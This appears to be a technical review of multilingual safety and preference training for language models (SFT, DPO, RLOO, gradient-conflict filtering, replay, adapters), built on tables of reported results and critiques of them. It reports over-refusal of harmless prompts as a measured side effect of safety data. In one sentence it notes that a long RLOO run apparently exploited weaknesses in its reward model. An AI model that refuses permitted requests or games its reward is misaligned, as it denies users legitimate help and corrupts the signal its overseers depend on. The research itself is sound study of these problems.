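The team meant the 15% mix to resemble real practice, while the 0% and 100% mixes mark the extremes. The 15% and 100% mixes contain the same number of safety pairs, so moving from 15% to 100% only removes the general data, which shrinks the set to less than a sixth of its size.

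For SFT, the researchers trained on GPT-4's preferred answers alone. Their main DPO runs started from an SFT model.

### More safety data under SFT and under DPO

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) give the complete results in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* and use them as the baseline for merged models. Harm reduction is the relative fall in the unsafe rate from the base model's 31.3%, measured on English red-teaming prompts translated into the other five languages. The win rate is against the base model on Dolly-200, with GPT-4 as the judge.

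| Mix | SFT: harm reduction (%) | SFT: win rate (%) | DPO: harm reduction (%) | DPO: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| 100% safety | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |

The largest safety gain came from training on general data alone. SFT cut the unsafe rate from 31.3% to about 18% with no safety data in the mix, and to 13.6% and about 11% with the mixes that included it. Command R+ wrote many of the general answers and GPT-4 chose among them. Both models had safety training, so some of their caution may have carried over through the answers.

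Under SFT, each increase in the safety share lowered the win rate, as in Self-Defence. Under DPO, the win rate held steady and then rose. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude from such results that the trade-off between safety and general performance is not necessarily inherent in language models.

Each win rate comes from 1,200 comparisons (200 prompts in each of six languages), so chance can shift it by a point or more. The full SFT decline of 5.2 points and the DPO rise of 4.3 are probably real, but the single steps of 2.6 points under SFT could be due to chance. Results also vary between training runs, and *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, discussed below, gives an idea of how much.

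The DPO result seems odd because there is no obvious reason for harmful prompts to make a model better at everyday questions. If each DPO model started from the SFT model trained on the same mix, preference training on 60,000 general pairs added 0.7 points to the win rate, while preference training on 5,457 pairs about hate speech, bombs and self-harm added 10.2.

The preference pairs are the most likely reason. SFT on refusals makes refusals more probable, whereas DPO learns only from the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Command R+ and Aya 23 35B would often both decline a harmful request, and when they do, their answers differ only in how well they are written. GPT-4 judged that quality both when building the training pairs and when evaluating outputs on Dolly-200. The sample outputs fit this explanation. Asked to list "inferior" races, the SFT model declines in a few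 sentences, while the DPO model opens with almost the same refusal and then offers to discuss the contributions of different communities.

The model learns less from the general pairs, because many of them compare a machine translation with a fluent answer. A model that already writes fluently gains little from learning to avoid translated prose, and in Hindi the translation was preferred more often than not. The mixes are also hard to compare because they differ in size, with a pass over the 0% mix involving eleven times as many updates as a pass over the 100% mix. These effects have not been tested separately, but a simple test could hold the size fixed and vary only the share of safety data.

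Two of the team's side experiments, both on the 15% mix, suggest that other settings matter besides the share of safety data.

| Training on the 15% mix | Unsafe rate (%) | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.3 | – | – | – |
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 21.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 5.7 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 13.6 | 67.4 | 27.0 | 5.4 |
| DPO straight from the base model | 22.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 13.3 |
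| DPO after SFT | 14.2 | 71.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |

Training on the preferred answer of each pair, instead of one picked at random, cut the unsafe rate by 7.4 points and raised the win rate by 8.6. Under SFT, no change in the share of safety data had as large an effect on either rate, though going from 0% to 100% came close for the unsafe rate. DPO without SFT did poorly on both measures. With 15% safety data, the safety gains came from SFT, and adding DPO afterwards barely changed the unsafe rate.

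Later work on other models also suggests that the quality of safety data matters more than its quantity. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into mathematics training for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A few examples from the Aegis safety dataset sharply reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. Adding more examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, made the models less safe, which the paper attributes to noisy labels. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts.

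*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose over-refusal unexpectedly nearly doubled after its developers expanded the harmful prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The general share of the mix had fallen from about 49% to 10.6%, and restoring it fixed most of the problem. The developers then ran a controlled scan of six training runs that differed only in the general share, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as the share rose. It was 9.2% at a 10% share, 5.4% at 30%, 21.2% at 50% and 9.2% again at 60%. With 184 test prompts per run, the jump from 5% to 21% is more than sampling error, which suggests that runs of a small model can differ widely for reasons unrelated to the mix. If the Aya runs varied even a third as much, the slopes in the SFT and DPO columns would mean little.

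### What a win rate over the base model hides

These tables compare every model with the same base model, an older checkpoint without the extra training. The all-safety SFT model's win rate of 64.8% therefore means it beat the base model comfortably. A loss of capability is visible only in comparison with the 0% mix, and a loss that was equal across all three mixes would not be visible at all.

In GPT-4's comparisons with the base model, DPO after SFT raised the win rate by 3.6 points over SFT alone but lowered the loss rate by only 0.9. The remaining 2.7 points came from fewer ties. Counting a tie as half a win would shrink the advantage to 2.3 points.

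The most serious omission is translation. On FLORES, every trained model did worse than the base model.

| 15% mix | Win rate (%) | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 67.4 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| DPO straight from the base model | 48.0 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| DPO after SFT | 71.0 | 25.7 | 29.5 |

The model with the most wins translated worst, losing about a fifth of its score both into and out of English, while the model with the fewest wins lost the least. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of translation examples in the training data, which makes it ordinary forgetting. A chattier style may also contribute, since any comment around a translation lowers its overlap with the reference. SFT and DPO after SFT had almost the same unsafe rate, 13.6% and 14.2%, but their scores for translation out of English differed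 by nearly four points.

The team gives FLORES scores only for the 15% mix, so whether the safety examples or the general ones lowered them is an open question. The experiments also don't measure over-refusal. Dolly-200 consists of everyday requests, which rarely trigger refusals, so a model trained only on harmful prompts could refuse every question about killing a computer process without losing any comparisons on that test set. Later corpora try to close that gap. *How I Aligned Your Model*, for example, fills the same templates with harmful and harmless content.

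Still, there is some outside support for using DPO to improve safety without reducing general skill. NASK, a Polish research institute, found that DPO on refusal data in several European languages could improve safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual exam. Because the exam has correct answers, this result does not depend on a judge's preferences or on comparison with a weak model.

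### The cost by language

Performance suffers more in some languages than in others, which the averages don't show. The table gives each language's win rate over the base model, in percent. With 200 prompts per cell, differences of less than about seven points could easily be chance.

| | SFT 0% | SFT 15% | SFT 100% | DPO 0% | DPO 15% | DPO 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.5 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
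| Hindi | 57.5 | 67.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| Arabic | 76.5 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 |
| French | 73.0 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Spanish | 77.0 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Russian | 67.5 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

Under SFT, going from no safety data to only safety data lowered English by 2 points, Spanish by 11 and Arabic by 14. French and Russian hardly changed, and Hindi rose and fell. Arabic and Spanish therefore account for most of the decline in the SFT averages. Under DPO, no language lost more than 3 points, and Hindi gained 12.

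The gains in safety were just as uneven. Under SFT, the 100% mix cut unsafe answers in Russian by 73%, against 34% for the 0% mix. In Hindi the reductions were 51% and 47%, so safety data barely helped there beyond general training.

Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that their methods particularly help languages under-represented in the base model's training data. They cite the 15% DPO model, which reduced unsafe answers by 72% in Hindi and 79% in Arabic but only 32% in French. Those figures come from prompts written by native speakers, which differ from language to language. On the translated set, where every language has the same prompts, the same model reduced unsafe answers by 69% in English, 58% in Arabic, 43% in Hindi and 42% in French. Because English improved most on this set, little evidence remains of a special benefit to under-represented languages. A further complication is that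 the Hindi speakers wrote in Latin letters, and the team converted their prompts to Devanagari by machine.

### Global and local harms

The team also asked whether a model trained only on universally recognised harms learns to decline local ones. They trained models on versions of the 15% mix with only global safety examples, only local ones, or both, and tested each model on the native speakers' prompts. The base model gave harmful answers to about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global prompts. The table gives the unsafe rates after training, in percent.

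| Safety examples in the mix | SFT, local prompts | SFT, global prompts | DPO, local prompts | DPO, global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 10.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global examples alone cut local harm by more than half, and under SFT the model came within a point of those trained with local examples. This helps developers because global prompts are much easier to collect and translate.

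Under DPO, training on local examples alone gave the lowest unsafe rates, even on global prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns something common to both kinds of harm. Perhaps local prompts, which are subtler, teach a broader idea of what harm is. But adding global examples raised the unsafe rate on global prompts from 8.0% to 12.9%, which is surprising because those examples are directly relevant. If the safety share stayed at 15%, the global examples would have displaced some local ones, which could explain part of the rise. Chance could explain the rest, since the three versions differ by less than two points under SFT. The transfer from global to local harm deserves more confidence than the finding that local data works best, because it appears under both methods.

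GPT-4 judged all of these responses, and the team concedes that it may be poorly calibrated for culturally specific prompts. For example, it would have to know who the Badjao are to recognize the harm in a fluent argument against schooling them. If it misses such cases, the local unsafe rates are too low both before and after training. French was the only language in which GPT-4 judged more answers to local prompts harmful after DPO than for the base model, although the overall unsafe rate for French fell.

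## Preference training in many languages at once

In the Aya Red-teaming experiments, each of the six languages had its own preference pairs. Developers who serve dozens of languages rarely have pairs for every language, so they need to know how many languages the pairs must cover and whether adding one language helps or harms the others.

### One, five and 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23 8B, which had pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. To make preference pairs, they took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Command R+ then answered each prompt directly in its language. Command, an older Cohere model that works best in English, answered in English, and the team translated its answers.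 A reward model ranked the translated answer second 91% of the time. So outside English, the pairs mostly teach a model to avoid the stilted style of machine translation.

The team trained on four sets of preference pairs. One had 50,000 English prompts. Another had 10,000 prompts in each of English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The last two covered all 23 languages, one with about 2,200 prompts per language and the other with 10,000.

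They trained on each set with two methods. DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of answers, here written by the Command models. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is online, meaning the model being trained writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores both. If the scores are 7 and 4, training makes the first answer more probable and the second less, in proportion to the difference of 3. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

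GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Aya 23 on Dolly-200. The table shows each model's lead, which is its win rate minus its loss rate in percentage points, because ties can keep a better model's win rate below 50%.

| Preference data | DPO: win rate (%) | DPO: lead | RLOO: win rate (%) | RLOO: lead | DPO: English win rate (%) | RLOO: English win rate (%) |
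|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 | 43.3 | 2.7 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| 5 languages, 10,000 each | 43.8 | 4.7 | 54.4 | 18.6 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| 23 languages, 2,200 each | 47.0 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 16.0 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| 23 languages, 10,000 each | 50.2 | 11.2 | 53.4 | 16.4 | 57.5 | 53.0 |

The paper's main win rate, 54.4%, comes from the five-language RLOO run, which lost 35.8% of its comparisons and tied the rest. The paper also reports a 69.5% win rate over Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, but for a different model, trained with RLOO on 230,000 prompts. The untuned Aya 23 already beat Gemma 62.1% of the time, so preference training added about seven points.

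RLOO improved a lot when training went beyond English, but going from five languages to 23 made no clear difference on these prompts. On a summarisation test in 15 languages, the same increase raised the win rate from 65.1% to 70.7%. DPO improved more steadily as languages and data were added, but never matched RLOO. RLOO may have an advantage because it corrects the model's own answers, whereas the DPO pairs, like the general pairs in the Aya Red-teaming mixes, mostly teach the model to avoid translated prose.

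The online RLOO run on 230,000 prompts got worse after half a pass through the data, and the team reports the run's best checkpoint. They suspect that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which may be less reliable in some languages.

Under DPO, English fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when the same 50,000 prompts were spread over 23 languages. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign of interference between languages. But the English data had shrunk from 50,000 prompts to about 2,200, and when all 23 languages had 10,000 prompts each, English reached 57.5%, its best result. A shortage of English examples explains the drop better than competition from other languages, and with only 200 test prompts, some of the drop could be chance.

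### Languages without preference data

After English-only training, the 22 other languages improved slightly, with a lead of 2 points under DPO and about 7 under RLOO. After RLOO on five languages, the 18 languages without preference data had a win rate of 54.9% and a lead of 19.4 points. The average win rate over all 23 languages was 54.4%, which implies about 52.6% for the five languages with preference data, so the other 18 did at least as well.

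This transfer depended on Aya 23's pretraining and SFT, which had included all 18 languages, so the model could already write in them and only had to apply what it had learned about which answers are better. The result offers little guidance for a language such as Somali, which barely appeared in the model's training data.

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) found limits to how well a related kind of training transfers between languages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces the better ones. A program checked the answers to generated puzzles, so no reward model was needed. The team trained nine models on eleven languages, one language at a time. On French puzzles, training in Spanish improved scores by 24.6 points, almost as much as training in French (25.6). On Swahili puzzles, training in Swahili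 improved scores by 32.2 points, while the next best language, Telugu, gave 20.5. Some combinations of model and training language also caused large losses on other tasks in other languages, which averaging the results would have hidden.

Dang and colleagues checked for lost skill with multiple-choice exams, school mathematics and three commonsense tests. Exam accuracy went from 48.2% to 48.5% under DPO and 48.0% under RLOO. Mathematics accuracy on MGSM fell from 36.6% to 36.1% under DPO and 35.1% under RLOO. They call this a minimal alignment tax, which is fair for the averages, but scores in individual languages changed more. Spanish mathematics fell from 45.2% to 38.4% under RLOO, and Japanese fell from 12.8% to 8.4% under DPO, though MGSM has only 250 questions per language.

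They did not test translation, unsafe rates or over-refusal. Translation is the most serious gap, because Aakanksha and colleagues found that DPO after SFT cut translation scores by about a fifth on another Aya 23 8B checkpoint.

### Why languages compete

Each language's examples produce a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. If the preferred answers are chatty in English and formal in Japanese, the two languages may need opposite changes to some of the same weights.

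Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, give an approximate formula for how a step taken for language i changes the loss for language j:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_j \approx -\eta\,\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_j \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_i\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the gradients conflict, and the step for language i raises the loss for language j.

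Suppose a model has only two weights, with an English gradient of (4, 2) and a Swahili gradient of (−2, 1). The dot product is 4 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −6, so the gradients conflict. The table shows three possible steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Gradient used for the step | Value | Change in English loss | Change in Swahili loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | (4, 2) | −0.200 | +0.060 |
| Average of the two | (1, 1.5) | −0.070 | +0.005 |
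| Average after projection | (0.4, 2.4) | −0.064 | −0.016 |

The average weights both languages equally, but the Swahili loss still rises because the English gradient is twice as long and dominates the average. Balancing the number of examples therefore does not guarantee that every language improves.

The last row uses projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. The English gradient becomes (4, 2) + 6/5 × (−2, 1) = (1.6, 3.2), which has a dot product of zero with the original Swahili gradient. The Swahili gradient becomes (−2, 1) + 6/20 × (4, 2) = (−0.8, 1.6). Updating with their average lowers both losses, though the English loss falls slightly less than it would with a plain average of the original gradients. With more than two languages, the method handles pairs in random order, and removing one conflict can bring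 back another.

Hoang and colleagues measured these gradient conflicts during SFT in eight languages. In Llama-3-8B, the gradients of different languages often conflicted. In Qwen3-8B, a stronger multilingual model, they mostly agreed, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, so the team resolved them separately in each block of weights, which also saves memory.

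Ordinary SFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's reading score on Belebele from 59.1 to 53.1 in the trained languages. With balanced sampling, which draws equally from each language, the score was 56.6, and with the best conflict-aware method it was 57.2. On this test, balancing the data recovered far more than resolving conflicts did. Across four models, the conflict-aware methods beat balanced sampling by 0.8 to 1.8 points in the trained languages, averaged over four tests.

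### CONGRAD

In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to preference training. They used the gradients to choose which preference pairs to train on, rather than changing the gradients during training.

To make preference pairs, the model writes four answers to each prompt and scores them from 0 to 5. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The team trains the model on these pairs with a version of DPO that discourages long answers, then repeats the process with the updated model, for a total of five rounds.

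Filtering begins in the second round. During each round, the team keeps a running average of each language's gradient, compressed to save memory. They apply PCGrad to these averages and add up the results to get one direction that reduces conflict between languages. In the next round, they compute the gradient of each new pair and keep the half of the pairs whose gradients point most nearly in that direction. In the two-weight example, a Swahili pair with gradient (0, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the projected average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and would rank near the top. One with gradient (−2, 0) has a similarity of −0.16 and would rank near the bottom.

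Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B were trained on 100 prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses to open-ended prompts with those of the starting models. The table gives average win rates in percent, after round five for Llama and round four for Gemma, where the filtered model peaked.

| Pairs used for training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (plain multilingual DPO) | 66.5 | 57.5 |
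| Random half | 66.3 | 54.3 |
| Half with the widest gap in self-assigned scores | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| Half with the best-aligned gradients (CONGRAD) | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| Half with the worst-aligned gradients | 64.1 | 55.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that languages interfere with each other during preference training and that their filter, CONGRAD, reduces the interference. CONGRAD clearly beat plain DPO, but so did a simpler filter that ignores language and keeps the pairs whose two responses differ most in score. The simpler filter achieved about two thirds of CONGRAD's gain on Llama and over 90% on Gemma, so much of the benefit may come from removing badly scored pairs. The two filters kept largely different pairs, so combining them might work better than using either alone. CONGRAD's advantage over the simpler filter was one to two points, and the team averaged results over repeated runs only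 for the random filter.

Results for single languages are also mixed. Llama's Arabic win rate was 71.3% after training on Arabic alone, 64.0% after plain multilingual DPO and 64.9% with CONGRAD. Interference may have caused the drop, in which case the filter barely reduced it, but a lack of Arabic data could also explain it, since the Arabic-only run had 1,000 Arabic prompts and the multilingual runs had 100. In Japanese, CONGRAD raised the rate from 74.0% to 84.0%, above the 76.5% from Japanese-only training.

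CONGRAD also helped in three languages outside the training set. With Llama, it raised the win rate over plain DPO from 65.0% to 73.8% in Hindi, from 69.3% to 72.5% in Vietnamese and from 66.3% to 71.5% in Russian.

The team tested for lost skill on Global MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. On Global MMLU, Llama scored 48.7% before training, 49.5% after plain DPO and 48.9% after CONGRAD, so filtering caused no loss but removed most of DPO's small gain. The team did not test translation, safety or over-refusal, and the study's ten languages are all fairly well resourced.

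Another approach keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) added a term to the preference loss meant to reduce the effect of pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 machine translations paired with human corrections. On a ten-point conversation test in seven languages, the average rose from 7.03 to 7.40, compared with 7.09 for DPO, though German fell from 7.43 to 7.07.

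### Tower+

A model can also lose general ability when developers train it mainly on one multilingual skill. Unbabel's Tower-v2, a 70-billion-parameter translation model, ranked first in 8 of 11 language pairs at a major translation competition in 2024. But on general chat prompts, it won only 4.0% of comparisons against Qwen2.5-72B. In *TOWER+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) redesigned the training recipe to recover general ability while keeping the translation quality.

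The new recipe has four stages:

1. **Continued pretraining.** The model trains on 32 billion tokens, or pieces of text. About two thirds are single-language text, a third are translations and 1% resemble instructions. The team then merges the result with the original model, which improved general performance with little effect on translation.
2. **SFT.** Translation tasks make up only 22% of the 1.3 million examples. The rest include mathematics, code and general instructions. For these, several strong open models supply candidate answers and a reward model picks the best.
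3. **Preference training.** The team uses a variant of DPO that gives more weight to answers the current model is likely to write. The pairs cover general prompts and translations, including Tower-v2 translations that professional linguists corrected.
4. **GRPO.** The model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as a translation with dates in the requested format.

In the table below, chat is the win rate against Qwen2.5-72B in five languages, and instruction following is accuracy on IFEval, a set of English instructions that a program can check. Translation quality is an automatic metric's score out of 100, reported separately for the 15 languages Tower-v2 was built for and for all 24 language variants tested.

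| Model | Chat (%) | Instruction following (%) | Translation, 15 | Translation, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2 70B | 4.0 | 51.2 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| Tower+ 72B | 54.5 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4 | 66.9 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| Tower+ 9B | 33.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 84.4 |

The larger Tower+ lost 0.6 points of translation quality in the original 15 languages. Its average over all 24 variants stayed the same because gains and losses cancelled out. Icelandic fell by 4.0 points and Ukrainian by 2.3, while Norwegian rose by 8.3.

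The new recipe does not account for the whole rise from 4.0% to 54.5%. Tower-v2 started from a Llama model, while Tower+ 72B started from Qwen2.5-72B, the same base model as its opponent in the chat test. That opponent, Qwen's instruction-tuned version, would score 50% against itself, so the recipe put Tower+ only 4.5 points above it. Rei and colleagues also attribute the lost translation quality to the Qwen base, because it is proficient in fewer languages.

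The 9-billion-parameter models are a fairer comparison because both start from Gemma 2. At this size, the Tower+ recipe raised the chat win rate by 20 points and translation quality by 8, though it also used far more translation data than a general developer would.

When the team tested the stages one by one on Gemma 2 9B, continued pretraining raised translation quality by 3.3 points across all languages but lowered chat performance. Preference training improved both translation and chat. GRPO improved only instruction following, and that gain disappeared after the team removed badly formatted prompts from the GRPO training data. The main conflict was between types of task, and a mixed set of preference pairs reduced it.

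Rei and colleagues tested general ability more directly than the other studies, but mostly in major languages. The chat prompts are in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, so Tower+'s chat ability in Icelandic or Ukrainian is unknown. The preference data include prompts about safety-critical situations, but the evaluation does not measure unsafe answers or over-refusal.

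## Replaying multilingual data and adding language adapters

Tower+ kept its chat ability because its developers mixed general prompts with translations. Replay applies the same idea to skills a model already has, by mixing a little of the old training data into the new. With adapters, developers instead freeze the main model and train a small set of added weights. Very few researchers have tried either method in multilingual safety training and reported scores for each language. Most of the evidence comes from translation, summarisation and projects that add languages to a model.

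### Replay as a second loss

With replay, training minimizes two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

L_new is the loss on the new task, such as refusing harmful requests in English. L_old is the loss on a sample of older data, such as web text in many languages, and λ sets how much that sample counts. Many developers instead draw a fixed share of the training examples from the old data, which has much the same effect.

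A small λ can be enough to preserve a language. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero. English refusals require the weights to sum to 2, so L_new = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Thai requires the second weight to stay at zero, so L_old = w₂². Training on English alone moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), where the English loss is 0 and the Thai loss is 1. Adding the Thai loss, even at λ = 0.01, moves the solution to (2, 0), where both losses are 0. The small λ works because the model can learn English refusals without changing the second weight. If English required the second weight to be 1, the two languages would conflict, and so small a λ would barely protect Thai.

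Replay entered alignment with InstructGPT. Its developers found that reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered scores on several public tests, including translation from French to English. They therefore added a pretraining term to the quantity that training maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

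Here r is the reward model's score, β sets the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and γ weights the new term, which rewards the model for predicting samples of pretraining text. Adding this term recovered much of the lost skill, and human raters liked the answers just as well, though translation was still worse than before alignment. Raising β instead worked less well. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to alignment prompts, which were almost all English, so it hardly measures changes in the model's French.

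### Models that answered in the wrong language

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (2022) is the founding study of forgetting in multilingual models. Vu, Barua and colleagues tuned mT5, a multilingual model from Google, to summarise how-to guides using only English examples, then tested it on guides in 17 other languages. The model often wrote its summaries partly or wholly in English. For the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, a language detector's average confidence that a summary was in the right language was 86% for French, 58% for Russian and 17% for Thai.

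English-only tuning mainly damaged the model's choice of output language, and the model kept some of its ability in these languages. Two of the researchers, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, read 50 summaries from each method and found sentences that mixed English with Vietnamese or Hindi but still made sense to a bilingual reader.

As a remedy, the team replaced 1% of the training examples with unlabelled web text in the target language, and the model had to fill in missing stretches of this text, as it had during pretraining. They tried shares up to 50%, and 1% worked best. The table shows summary quality before and after this change, measured by overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. In prompt tuning, the model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only 100 added vectors that precede the input.

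| Model and method | French | Vietnamese | Russian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 million parameters, all weights tuned | 22.4 → 30.0 | 21.9 → 31.1 | 15.3 → 24.1 | 17.9 → 25.2 |
| 13 billion, all weights tuned | 35.5 → 39.5 | 34.0 → 38.3 | 27.2 → 32.3 | 30.1 → 32.4 |
| 580 million, prompt tuning | 23.8 → 20.3 | 24.4 → 23.1 | 14.3 → 16.1 | 17.3 → 20.9 |
| 13 billion, prompt tuning | 37.4 → 36.9 | 38.0 → 37.2 | 29.2 → 26.2 | 37.4 → 37.4 |

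When all the weights were tuned, replay helped in every language and did not hurt performance in English. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 when tuned on real Thai summaries, and replay closed only about an eighth of the gap to that score. In French, it closed almost half the gap. Replaying text from all the languages together worked nearly as well as replaying only the target language, so developers don't need to know in advance which language a user will choose.

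Under prompt tuning, replay hurt French and Vietnamese, and in the small model it lowered the English score from 29.8 to 23.5. The small model already wrote its French summaries mostly in French, so replay had little to repair and probably used up some of the limited capacity in the 100 vectors. In the 13-billion-parameter model under prompt tuning, replaying the target language improved none of these four languages. These results contradict Vu and colleagues' conclusion that mixing in multilingual text is always helpful. Replay seems worth using only where forgetting is severe.

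The method is attractive for low-resource languages because it uses unlabelled text, so developers need neither translated prompts nor native-speaking annotators. But web text contains few refusals, so replaying it, like training on ordinary Swahili alone, may raise the unsafe rate as fluency improves.

### Languages learned one after another

In many projects, the new training data is in a new language. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning* (Winata, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trained a small multilingual model on up to 51 languages in sequence. It measured forgetting as the average drop in a language's score from just after the model learned it to the end of the sequence.

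Replay cut the average fall in score from 16.9 points to about 11 on recognising names in text, and from 7.9 to 6.0 on labelling the details in a spoken command. It made no difference on classifying the command's purpose. Lowering the learning rate before each new language, without replay, did better than replay on all three tasks, with falls of 4.2, 5.2 and 1.6 points. A lower learning rate overwrites less of what the model has learned and doesn't require storing old data. Combining the two methods gave the least forgetting on the first two tasks, with falls of 3.8 and 3.3 points.

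Replay made a much larger difference in a speech model. In *MEUSLI*, Concina, Fong and colleagues (2026) connected a speech encoder to a language model through a small trainable module so that the system could transcribe 28 European languages. They then tuned it on 30 hours of Ukrainian. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken and can therefore exceed 100%.

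| Language | Before Ukrainian | After Ukrainian only | After Ukrainian with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 107 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| English | 6.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| German | 7.8 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Italian | 3.3 | 39.3 | 5.9 |
| Danish | 14.7 | 40.0 | 18.7 |
| French | 7.8 | 68.9 | 8.0 |
| Spanish | 4.1 | 90.3 | 4.8 |
| Polish | 8.7 | 100.6 | 11.0 |
| Czech | 11.3 | 108.0 | 15.2 |

Performance dropped most in Polish and Czech, the two languages here most closely related to Ukrainian, and the tuned model produced Ukrainian words for other languages. Replaying 1,000 recordings per language undid nearly all of the damage but made Ukrainian about one point worse. The average error rate over the eight older languages rose from 8.0 to 59.0 without replay, and to 9.8 with it.

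Concina and colleagues describe the recovered error rates as near the originals. That fits French and Spanish better than Czech, where errors remained a third higher than before, or Italian, where they remained nearly four fifths higher. The replay set may not be small either. If it covered all 28 languages, it held 28,000 recordings, which at about five seconds each is more audio than the 30 hours of Ukrainian.

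### Protecting layers instead of replaying data

Developers who no longer have the old data can try to protect the weights that carry the old skill. *Specializing Without Forgetting* tested this while continuing the pretraining of Gemma-3-4B on 32 languages from five families. The researchers trained one model on all the languages together, then reset six neighbouring layers at a time to their original weights to see which skills returned. Restoring six middle layers recovered 5.9 points of reading accuracy but lowered translation scores by 3.5. Restoring six late layers barely affected reading and lowered translation scores by 18.5.

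Next they trained a separate model for each language family, with the six most promising layers frozen. They chose different layers for each test because reading and translation depended on different ones.

| Continued pretraining | Reading (Belebele, %) | Translation (FLORES, character overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| All 32 languages together | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| One model per family | 69.6 | 44.1 |
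| One model per family, six layers frozen | 71.1 | 43.1 |

Splitting the languages into families and freezing layers raised reading scores 10.9 points above joint training, but the split accounted for 9.4 of those points. Freezing itself added 1.5 points and slightly lowered translation scores. The gain did not extend to 22 related languages left out of training, where the frozen models scored slightly higher in reading than the unfrozen ones but lower than the original model. The study did not include replay, so how it compares with freezing on the same model is unknown. No single set of layers protected every skill, so a developer who froze the layers that best preserve reading during alignment could still lose translation ability.

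### How an adapter works

The most common adapter is a low-rank update, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Take one weight matrix W₀, which turns an input vector x into an output vector h. The developers freeze W₀ and add two thin matrices, A and B:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only A and B. Afterwards, developers can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on when they need it, or add BA to W₀ permanently. BA is a task vector for W₀ with a rank of at most 8.

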